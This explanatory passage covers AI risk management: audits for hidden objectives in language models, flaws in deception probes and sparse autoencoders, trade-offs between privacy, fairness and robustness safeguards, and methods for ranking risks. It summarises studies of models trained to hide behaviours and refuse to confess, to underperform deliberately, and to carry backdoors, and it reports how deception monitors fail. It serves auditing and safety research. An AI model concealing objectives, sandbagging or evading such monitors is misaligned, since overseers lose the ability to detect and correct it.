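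Not every edit that changes a gender signal makes decisions fairer. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared three methods for switching the gender represented in a model's activations. With each method, a gender classifier almost always detected the new gender. With the language model BERT, however, one method left a fairness gap across professions of 0.154 and identified professions less accurately than the other two, which left gaps of about 0.11. An engineer who checked only whether the gender signal had changed would have missed these differences.

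### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Interpretability might also reveal an objective that a model conceals. Samuel Marks and other researchers tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the experiment also used techniques that don't require looking inside the model, such as having it write the user's next message. Four teams and one model are also too few to establish a reliable success rate.

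Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. A separate AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

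| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus an internal edit meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best set-ups all used a helper model to produce varied prompts, and none looked inside the target. The benefit of interpretability depended on how the researchers had trained the target. In the most favourable case, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The agent sometimes followed false leads, for example when the honesty edit made a model confess to faults it did not have.

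Individual tools did help with particular problems. One of the models argued against AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this through ordinary conversation in only 1 of 16 investigations, but in 8 when it received a list of active internal features, some of them related to AI governance. Two of the helper-model set-ups succeeded in 15.

These results may understate what interpretability can do for a skilled human auditor, because the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that often ignored useful tools or misread their output. They may also overstate how well interpretability works on behaviours that develop gradually, because the researchers implanted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer internal traces. Behavioural tests have failed too, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors without internal access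 could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Probes that measure the wrong thing

Many of these methods depend on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A probe trained to tell false answers from truthful ones may instead learn any other difference between the two sets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that correlate with the intended concept. For instance, a gender probe for the fictional company might detect nursing experience instead of gender.

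von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 and required the answer in square brackets. The model's answer was either "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is false but follows the instruction. A probe that tracks obedience rather than truth will prefer "[11]". The researchers also tested whether probes confuse truth with the likelihood of an answer or with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Every one of the eight failed at least one of the three tests.

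*Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, found that existing deception probes often raised false alarms on honest answers that look deceptive, such as sarcasm or a translation of somebody else's lie. An employer that used such a probe to monitor its hiring model could waste a lot of time checking honest answers and start to ignore the warnings.

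Better training may solve part of the problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured how often a probe gives a deceptive answer a higher score than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training on more varied styles restored the average to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a new probe that passed their own three tests, though it may fail others.

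A single detector for every kind of deception seems less promising. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal probe improved on the usual method by 0.032 on the same scale. Using the best probe for each type of deception raised the improvement to 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which type of deception they are worried about and select a probe for it, which is a good reason to do the identification stage before buying a tool.

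### Do sparse autoencoders find real concepts?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active "features", in the hope that people can recognise each one as a concept. One such network produced the list of features that helped expose the model opposed to AI regulation. If the features were the real building blocks of a model's computation, an auditor could look through them and find race, sex or deception without knowing in advance to search for them.

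*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four designs accounted for 71% of the data's variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Rare features were the most likely to be missed. This is worrying for an auditor, who may be looking for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

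On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values. The restricted versions did almost as well:

| Test | Ordinary version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| How well a language model could describe the features, as scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
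| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But some of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. In one, each feature's direction $d$ had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $r$. If $f$ is a real feature at right angles to $r$, the autoencoder can learn $d = 0.8r + 0.6f$, which stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. So although the comparison shows that the usual tests are too easy to pass, it doesn't rule out that trained autoencoders learn something.

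Practical tests of sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used them to build probes under four difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders sometimes helped on individual data sets, but adding them to simpler methods produced no consistent improvement. The researchers say autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

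### What a risk manager can infer today

If a probe detects applicants' sex inside a hiring model, that information is probably available to the model. The probe doesn't show that the model used it, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also points out in its discussion of hiring audits. The manager should therefore run a paired test before changing the estimated risk very much.

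An experiment that changes the activations is stronger evidence, though the size of the change matters. If a gap shrinks when researchers neutralise a signal, they learn roughly how much the signal contributed in that setting, whereas pushing it far beyond its normal range shows only that it can affect the decision. Either way, showing that an edit made hiring fairer requires measuring interview rates again, preferably with prompts that the engineers did not use to design the edit.

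The manager should give little weight to the reasons a model writes for its own decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the demographic signal. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer that read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.

Before relying on a probe, the manager can ask how often it raises false alarms, whether a simpler method does as well, and what happens when the intended property and its likely substitutes would give opposite answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends applying the same unchanged probe under different conditions, as well as reporting the results of retrained probes. If engineers only use probes retrained for each condition, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the probe or the model.

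It is even harder to draw conclusions when an audit finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and $d$ the probability that the auditors would find it if it existed. If they never raise a false alarm, the probability after a clean audit is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1 - pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. A clean audit would reduce it to about 4.5% at the 58% success rate of the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, but only to about 8% at the 22% average for the kind of model that was hardest to audit. Real auditors also raise false alarms, and the experiment could not measure how often, because all 56 of its models had a hidden behavior.

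## When does reducing one risk increase another?

If a hospital publishes a count of patients with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it can use Laplace noise, a standard kind of random noise, with a scale of $1/\varepsilon = 2$. The standard error of the count is then

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 2.8$$

The size of the noise doesn't depend on the true count. An error of 2.8 is 0.03% of a group of 10,000 patients, but 14% of a group of 20. Privacy protection therefore reduces accuracy more for small groups.

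This can interfere with a fairness audit. Imagine that an employer interviews 10 of 20 applicants from group $a$ and 5,000 of 10,000 from group $b$, so the true selection ratio is 1. If the employer adds the same noise to the numbers of interviews before giving them to an auditor, the ratio will fall below 0.80 whenever the noise lowers group $a$'s count by more than 2. The probability of this is

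$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.5 \times 2} \approx 18\%$$

The auditor would see a false warning sign nearly one time in five.

Small groups also get worse results when engineers train a model with differential privacy. The usual method caps how much any one record can change the model in each training step, then adds noise to the total change. If the cap is 1, a record from a common group that would have changed the model by 0.5 keeps its full influence. A record from a rare group, which the model still handles badly, might have changed it by 4, and the cap removes three quarters of that. As a result, the model learns too little about the group where it most needs to improve.

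*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reports that differentially private training widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that the gap grows as the privacy guarantee gets stronger (smaller $\varepsilon$). Rare records also get weaker protection in practice, so people in small groups can lose both accuracy and privacy.

Separate specialists can miss such conflicts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about collaborations in which one side handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. These conflicts are the strongest technical reason for managing the risks jointly, though separate teams could also catch them by running each other's tests after every change.

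### Overfitting and memorisation

*SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", surveys how safeguards affect risks they were not designed for. Its main claim is that many of these effects come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record $i$:

$$\text{mem}_i = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

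If a lending model classifies an unusual applicant correctly 95% of the time when her record is in the training data, but only 30% of the time when it isn't, her memorization score is the difference, 0.65. The model has memorized her answer rather than learned a general rule that covers her.

Duddu and colleagues list the factors that make a model overfit or memorise:

| Where the factor arises | Factors |
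|---|---|
| Training data | Number of records; how many rare types of record there are; number of attributes per record; how far the model learns attributes that stay reliable in new data |
| Training method | Smoothness of the loss function; how differently the model behaves on training data and other data, on different groups, and from copies of itself; distance of records from the decision boundary |
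| Model | Capacity, or number of parameters |

Adversarial training can damage privacy, partly because of how it changes the decision boundary, which is the dividing line between, for example, applicants the model approves and applicants it rejects. To resist attacks, the model has to fit altered copies of its training records as well as the originals, which bends the boundary around particular records. Its behaviour on those records then differs more from its behaviour on records of people outside the training data. An attacker can use this difference to find out whether somebody was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the data came from a clinic for a particular illness, knowing that somebody was in it is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

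Group fairness can expose people in a similar way. To reach similar error rates across groups, a model may memorise some minority records and move the decision boundary closer to the minority. Memorisation makes membership inference easier, and the closer boundary lets an attacker cause a wrong answer with a smaller change to the input. The new risk may therefore fall on the people the safeguard was meant to help. Duddu and colleagues note that the membership inference result assumes a fairness measure based on error rates, and that nobody knows whether it holds for measures based on selection rates.

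The survey covers seven safeguards and eight risks. The directions it reports for five safeguards and four risks are:

| Safeguard | Attacks on inputs | Membership inference | Inferring race, sex or similar traits | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Higher | Not studied | Higher |
| Removing outliers from the data | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Differential privacy | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
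| Group fairness | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Explanations | Higher | Higher | Higher | Mixed |

Each of the five safeguards increases at least one other risk. But the table shows only the direction of each effect, so "higher" could mean a trivial increase. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a paper about two safeguards that interfere with each other than about two that have no effect on each other.

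Some of these tradeoffs have exceptions. One study found that private training can make a model robust to attacks if engineers choose the right settings. But private models can also seem robust because the noise added during training disrupts the most common kind of attack, while other attacks still work.

### Can the theory predict new conflicts?

To predict an effect that nobody has studied, an engineer looks for a factor that the safeguard changes and the risk varies with. If the safeguard raises a factor that the risk grows with, the risk should increase. If it lowers that factor, or raises one that the risk shrinks with, the risk should fall. When several factors imply different effects, the engineer has to judge which matters most, so the method still depends on expertise.

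Duddu and colleagues found 14 untested combinations of a safeguard and a risk, and tried two of them. Group fairness makes a model's outputs more similar across groups, and attackers who reconstruct people's data exploit differences between groups. Fairness should therefore make reconstruction harder. The researchers trained a model on US census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, then trained an attack model to recover the person's attributes from the prediction:

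| | Ordinary model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio by sex | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Selection ratio by race | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Attacker's reconstruction error | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With ten attributes per person, the attacker did worse against the fair model, as predicted. With 20 or 30, reconstruction was already difficult, and fairness made almost no difference.

They also predicted that explanations would help an attacker learn about the training data as a whole, such as whether half of the people in it were women or only a tenth. With 15 attributes, an attacker who saw one type of explanation guessed correctly 81% of the time, but with 35 the rate was 50%, no better than chance. So explanations can reveal such information, but the experiment didn't test whether they reveal more than the model's ordinary predictions do.

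Both predictions were right, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. Random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time, and the researchers chose these tests because they already had the code. The theory also fits nearly all of the earlier results in the survey, but Duddu and colleagues drew their factors from the same literature. They acknowledge finding correlations rather than causes.

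### A rule for combining safeguards

An engineer also needs to know whether two safeguards will work together. For example, explanations make a model easier to steal, but the owner can still identify a stolen copy by its watermark. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into the model, such as giving a particular answer to any picture with a white patch.

With 11 safeguards there are 55 pairs and over 2,000 possible combinations, which would be expensive to test. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a quicker method called Def\Con. It assumes that a later safeguard can spoil an earlier one either by overwriting its changes or by removing something it relied on. The engineer asks up to four questions:

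1. Do both safeguards operate at the same stage, that is, before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later safeguard change the whole model or data set? If so, they conflict. If it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier safeguard rely on a weakness in the model? If not, they are compatible.
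4. Does the later safeguard remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

A watermark relies on the same weakness as a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger produces a wrong answer. If a model's owner plants a watermark and a security team later removes backdoors, the team will probably remove the watermark too.

Duddu and colleagues compared their rule with a simpler one, which treats safeguards as compatible if and only if they operate at different stages. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule identifies correctly. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts:

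$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{3}{3}\right) = 90\%$$

The simpler rule scored 40%. However, the researchers had used earlier work to design Def\Con, so this was not an independent test.

They then tested 30 new pairs on a set of clothing images and a set of face images. Def\Con was right about 27, including all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. One of the three missed conflicts disappeared when they adjusted the safeguards' settings, which raised the score to 86%. The simpler rule scored 36% before this adjustment.

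All five conflicts that Def\Con detected arose when backdoor removal followed watermarking. It did not detect a conflict between adversarial training and deleting model parameters that seemed to store a backdoor. On the face images, deleting these parameters cut accuracy under attack from 37% to zero. The researchers suspect that the same parameters stored both the backdoor and the defence.

They also left out ten pairs in which both safeguards operate during training, including differential privacy with group fairness, differential privacy with adversarial training, and adversarial training with group fairness. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, but other researchers have combined some of these safeguards by modifying them. The rule can therefore help developers avoid adding a watermark that another safeguard would make ineffective, but there is little evidence yet that it can predict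 conflicts between research areas.

### Can a better method remove the conflict?

Some conflicts are mathematical. As Duddu and colleagues note, Cummings and others showed in 2019 that no accurate yes-or-no classifier can be both differentially private and fair between groups. The reasoning for exact fairness starts from the definition of differential privacy. If two data sets $D$ and $D'$ of the same size differ in $k$ records, then for any set $S$ of models that the training procedure $M$ might produce,

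$$P(M(D') \in S) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\, P(M(D) \in S)$$

If the procedure could produce a model from one data set, it could therefore produce the same model from any other data set of that size. For any lending model that approves some applicants and rejects others, we can invent a data set in which the model rejects every creditworthy person in group $a$ and approves every creditworthy person in group $b$. Since the procedure could produce this model from that data set, it can guarantee fairness only if every model it produces gives all applicants the same answer, which would make the models useless to a lender.

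This proof has limited practical importance because the unfair result may be extremely unlikely. With 1,000 differing records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the lower bound is $e^{-1000}$ times the original probability, a factor with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. The proof does not apply to a lender who accepts a small gap between groups and a negligible chance of a larger one. Yaghini and colleagues combined privacy with fairness in 2023, and other researchers have done so with some loss of accuracy.

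A model can in principle be both private and robust, but training for both makes it perform worse. Adversarial training works better with a large model that can fit the altered examples, while private training gives a better balance of privacy and accuracy with a small one. Each method also lowered accuracy on its own in tests by Duddu and colleagues, where accuracy on ordinary face images was 80% without safeguards, 73% with adversarial training and 74% with differential privacy. Hayes and others found in 2022 that models trained for both goals do worse on new data. Other researchers reduced the loss in performance by training on public data, which needs no privacy protection, before using the private records.

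An apparent cost can also be an illusion. If $H$ is the set of all models the developer could choose, $H_F$ is the set of those that meet a fairness requirement, and $L$ is the average loss, then

$$\min_{h \in H_F} L(h) \ge \min_{h \in H} L(h)$$

because $H_F$ is part of $H$. The two sides can be equal, however. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, points out that developers can often find many models with almost the same accuracy, some much fairer than others. He also objects to treating a trade-off between two measurements as a trade-off between the values behind them. In the hiring example, if the recruiters whose decisions trained the model had undervalued one group, a fairer model would match those decisions less often and score lower on accuracy, but it might still choose better workers.

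Other conflicts are side effects of a particular method. To protect a model from poisoned data, engineers may delete outliers, the records least like the rest. Records from a small minority can look like outliers because there are few of them, so the filter may delete them too. Researchers have corrected this by adjusting the outlier scores for group membership, or by training the detector to give scores that don't depend on the group. Both remedies require data on race or sex, which the privacy specialist may not want the company to hold. An attacker might also try to disguise poisoned records as those of minority applicants, so the security team should repeat its tests after the correction.

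Deleting outliers to prevent leaks can also shift the privacy risk from one person to another. A model tends to memorise unusual records. If engineers delete these records and retrain the model, it memorises the most unusual of the remaining ones, and the people in those records become easier to identify than before.

### When safeguards help each other

Group fairness can protect privacy. If a model's decisions are similar across groups, an attacker who sees only the decision learns less about the person's race or sex. Both a proof and experiments support this when fairness is measured by equal selection rates. In one study, an attacker still inferred these traits from a fair model, but the attacker knew which fairness method the developers had used and its settings.

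Differential privacy may help against poisoned data, because it limits the influence of every record, including the attacker's. In their paper on combining safeguards, Duddu and colleagues count differential privacy and protection against poisoning as compatible. They were more cautious in an earlier survey, which cited evidence that the benefit came from particular training settings rather than from privacy itself. A company that relies on differential privacy for both privacy and resistance to poisoning should test the resistance separately.

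Adversarial training makes it easier to see which features of an input drive a model's decision, which helps anyone who has to explain the decision. According to Duddu and colleagues, the same clarity helps attackers reconstruct training data, so whether it is beneficial depends on who can see inside the model. An employer could give auditors this access but deny it to the public.

Some sets of three safeguards can also work together. Duddu and colleagues report five successful examples, including the combination of adversarial training, explanations and a watermark. With all three, accuracy under attack on the clothing images was 79%, slightly above the 77% for adversarial training alone. But the explanations had an error of 0.96, compared with 0.12 when used alone, so an auditor might not call the combination a success.

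### Do language models have the same conflicts?

Most of this research used small models that sort images or rows of a table into a few classes. Newer experiments on language models also show that safeguards interfere with one another. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tested 14 models with added safeguards and measured risks that the safeguards did not target. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change. Most of these changes increased risk, and some risks more than doubled.

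This is far more than chance would produce, but a doubling from 1% to 2% matters much less than one from 20% to 40%. The effects varied between models and safeguards, and many were asymmetric. A safety measure might weaken privacy, for example, without a privacy measure weakening safety, so a company would have to test how each measure affects the other risk. The researchers also changed the activity of selected neurons to see how this affected each risk, so interpretability can help explain conflicts between risks as well as find bias.

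Alignment training can have such side effects too. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how training on general human preferences affects toxicity, stereotypical bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training often made models worse on these measures. This is plausible if the people who compare answers mostly reward helpfulness, since they may never see a question that leads the model to reveal a stereotype or somebody's address. But a score for stereotypes doesn't show whether safety training changes the share of women a model would select for interviews.

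The order of the safeguards also matters, because companies often add them one at a time. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applied safety, privacy and fairness methods in sequence to two of Google's Gemma models. Applying one privacy method after one kind of safety training raised one model's safety score and lowered the other's. Engineers therefore can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another, even within the same family.

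Adapting a model for ordinary use can also weaken a safeguard. If a hospital trains a general chatbot further on medical conversations, the chatbot may lose some of its safety training. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two ways to prevent this: mixing safety examples into the new training, or keeping the model's parameters close to their original values. If the hospital mixes in safety examples, the trade-off between safety and capability depends partly on how similar the data are. If it restricts the parameters, the trade-off depends on how sensitive the original model is to small changes. These results are theoretical, so the hospital would still need to measure the trade-off in its own chatbot.

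Some of the conflicts in language models seem avoidable. *The Tug of War Within* (2024) found that training a model to be more aware of privacy made it significantly less aware of fairness. Suppressing neurons linked to both, without further training, improved fairness awareness by 12.2% and privacy awareness by 14.0% in Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, with no reported loss of general ability. The original conflict was therefore a side effect of the training method. But unlike differential privacy, greater privacy awareness doesn't limit what the model could reveal from its training data.

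How much performance a model loses to real privacy protection also depends on the method. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) compared ways to adapt a language model with differential privacy. Changing all the parameters worked well, as did LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Prefix-tuning, which trains a short sequence of numbers placed before the model's input, lost a lot of performance. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which carefully chosen settings kept private models competitive.

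LoRA may reduce leaks even without added noise. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that LoRA lowered privacy risks about as much as differentially private training did, while using much less computing power. This fits the theory that models with less capacity memorise less, since LoRA adjusts far fewer parameters. But LoRA lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, so an untested attack could still succeed.

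The older findings therefore apply only partly to language models. Memorisation still matters, since language models can repeat training text word for word, and Duddu and colleagues expect dataset and model size to remain important. Other parts of their theory are harder to apply. A chatbot that writes free text has no single boundary like the one between approved and rejected applicants, so an engineer can't explain conflicts between its risks by a record's distance from that boundary. A company that adds adversarial training to a chatbot has good reason to test for leaks and bias, but it shouldn't assume that both will get worse because they did in an image classifier.

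When testing confirms a conflict and no available method removes it, someone has to decide which loss to accept. Def\Con doesn't help with this decision. Duddu and colleagues left the size of trade-offs out of Def\Con because a 5% loss of one protection may be much worse than a 10% loss of another, and they know of no measure that covers both.

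## Can different kinds of harm be compared on one scale?

Imagine that an AI company has listed three risks from its language model. Employers who use the model to screen applicants may wrongly reject people because of their sex or race, the model may leak personal data, and somebody may use it to cause a catastrophe. The company can't afford to deal with all three at once. One way to choose is to multiply each harm by its probability:

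| Risk | Probability per year | Harm | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rejections | 0.5 | €2 million | €1 million |
| Data leak | 0.05 | €10 million | €0.5 million |
| Catastrophic misuse | 0.0001 | €50 billion | €5 million |

Misuse comes first on these invented figures, but its probability is much harder to estimate than those of the other two risks. The company can count rejected applicants and look up how often similar firms leak data, but it has no past catastrophes to count. If the probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected loss from misuse is between €50,000 and €50 million a year, which could make it the smallest of the three risks or by far the largest.

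### Expected loss

An economist might reply that the company can simply average over its uncertainty. If each factor of ten within the range is equally likely to contain the true probability, the average expected loss is

$$50\text{ billion} \times \frac{10^{-3}-10^{-6}}{\ln 1000} \approx 7.2\text{ million}$$

Misuse would still come first, but about 90% of its average comes from probabilities above one in 10,000. If the company decided that one in 10,000 was the highest plausible value, the average would fall to about €1.1 million, roughly the same as for biased rejections. The ranking therefore depends on the highest probability the company considers plausible, which is mostly a matter of opinion.

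*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian methods, which start from experts' beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. This works well for frequent events, but estimates for rare ones improve slowly. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the annual probability were one in a thousand, and almost certain if it were one in a million, so that record would barely help distinguish the two probabilities. Tests of what an AI model can do would probably be more informative.

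Kolt, a legal scholar, argued in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024 that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes, because policymakers tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. A company that considered only the worst case would use the €50 million figure and put misuse first. But anyone who could imagine a larger catastrophe could then claim the whole budget. Giving the worst outcomes moderate extra weight avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the weight.

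The company could not decide where to spend its money from a reliable ranking of the risks alone. If nobody knows how to reduce the largest risk, a cheap remedy for a smaller one may prevent more harm.

### Can methods from nuclear power improve the estimates?

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. If an attacker must complete every step, the probability of success is

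$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

where each $p_k$ is the probability of completing step $k$ after the earlier ones. If either of two routes would do, the probability is $1-(1-p_a)(1-p_b)$. For example, an attacker with a 30% chance of getting in through a fake email and a 20% chance through a software flaw has a 44% chance of getting in, if the two are independent. If three more steps each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 5.5% of the time.

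Ziosi and colleagues describe two frameworks from 2025 that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation to AI. The first, by Campos and others, covers the whole risk process. The second, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) by Wisakanto and others, concentrates on identifying and analysing risks. Its assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, then combine the estimates in a report card.

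The traditional method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says this suits a reactor better than a language model, which people use for almost anything and whose errors may be hard to notice. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) adds that nuclear technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make a risk estimate obsolete within months. The article suggests learning from finance and cybersecurity instead.

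Some of the most detailed results so far concern cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They first estimated these factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular test problems. Nine security experts estimated these changes for one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller firms, and a language model playing five different experts estimated them for all nine kinds.

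In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The decreases in the other two may be partly an artefact. Some of the original estimates included a small chance of enormous losses, and the language model often replaced these estimates with narrower ranges, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

The estimates also depended heavily on who made them. For ransomware, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. The experts and the model agreed fairly closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences multiply, so if each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the total is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

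In the comments under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this approach, one of the modellers conceded that relying on only two cybersecurity tests was probably its main limitation. A critic suggested that asking experts directly about the final outcome might be better. That could well be as accurate, but a detailed model lets people find the step they disagree about.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, also reports a wide range. Security experts and skilled forecasters considered a scenario in which AI had made elite hacking ability widely available. Their median estimate of the expected annual damage from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey was a pilot, and the result does not indicate how likely this scenario is.

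*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to use expected harm to set common limits for AI companies. For cyberattacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. So even the present cost of a common crime is uncertain by a factor of ten, before anyone estimates how much AI adds to it.

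For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to justify any figure. For AI systems that automate AI research, they measured how much faster AI was progressing rather than how much harm it would do. Across the three categories, they therefore produced an amount of money, a list of missing evidence and a rate of progress, which nobody can rank against one another. All three categories concern dangers from highly capable systems, so a company that wanted to compare them with biased hiring would need another model.

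### Risk matrices

Organisations that lack reliable numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such a grid can rank risks wrongly. Put severity $x$ and probability $y$ on scales from 0 to 1, so that the size of a risk is $xy$. All risks of size $n$ then lie on the curve

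$$y = \frac{n}{x}$$

This curve slopes downwards, while the sides of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so it cuts across cells. No colouring can therefore rank every pair of risks correctly.

We might at least want every red risk to be larger than every green one. Then a red cell can't share a side with a green cell. If it did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that side would pass through both cells, and some risks in the green cell would be larger than some in the red one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) works through this proof and the conditions Cox added. Only one pattern of three colours on a three-by-three grid meets all the conditions. Every cell with the lowest severity or the lowest probability is green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow.

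Even this pattern ranks some risks wrongly. If the categories divide each scale into equal thirds, a risk with a severity of 0.32 and a probability of 0.98 is green, while one with 0.35 for both is yellow. But severity times probability is 0.31 for the green risk and only 0.12 for the yellow one.

The company's three risks have a similar problem. If it divided severity evenly from zero to €50 billion, and probability from zero to one, all three would be green. It would probably choose narrower categories for small harms, such as these:

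| Probability per year | Under €5 million | €5–100 million | Over €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | Green: biased rejections | Yellow | Red |
| 1–20% | Green | Yellow: data leak | Yellow |
| Under 1% | Green | Green | Green: catastrophic misuse |

The data leak now has the highest priority, although it has the smallest expected loss. The company could make the bottom-right cell red, but that cell also covers a one-in-a-billion chance of losing €200 million, which is an expected loss of 20 cents a year.

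*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound leak would get a higher severity rating and therefore a higher priority. Yet the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

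Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example under 10%. They can even do worse than random choice when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. For example, a two-by-two matrix might rate a risk green if its severity and probability are both below 0.5, and yellow, the higher rating, if only one is. If severity and probability always add up to 0.75, their product is above 0.125 for every green risk and at most 0.125 for every yellow one, so the matrix gets every comparison between the colours wrong. Real risks don't follow such an exact rule, but algorithms do cause many frequent, small harms, and the catastrophes people fear from them are rare.

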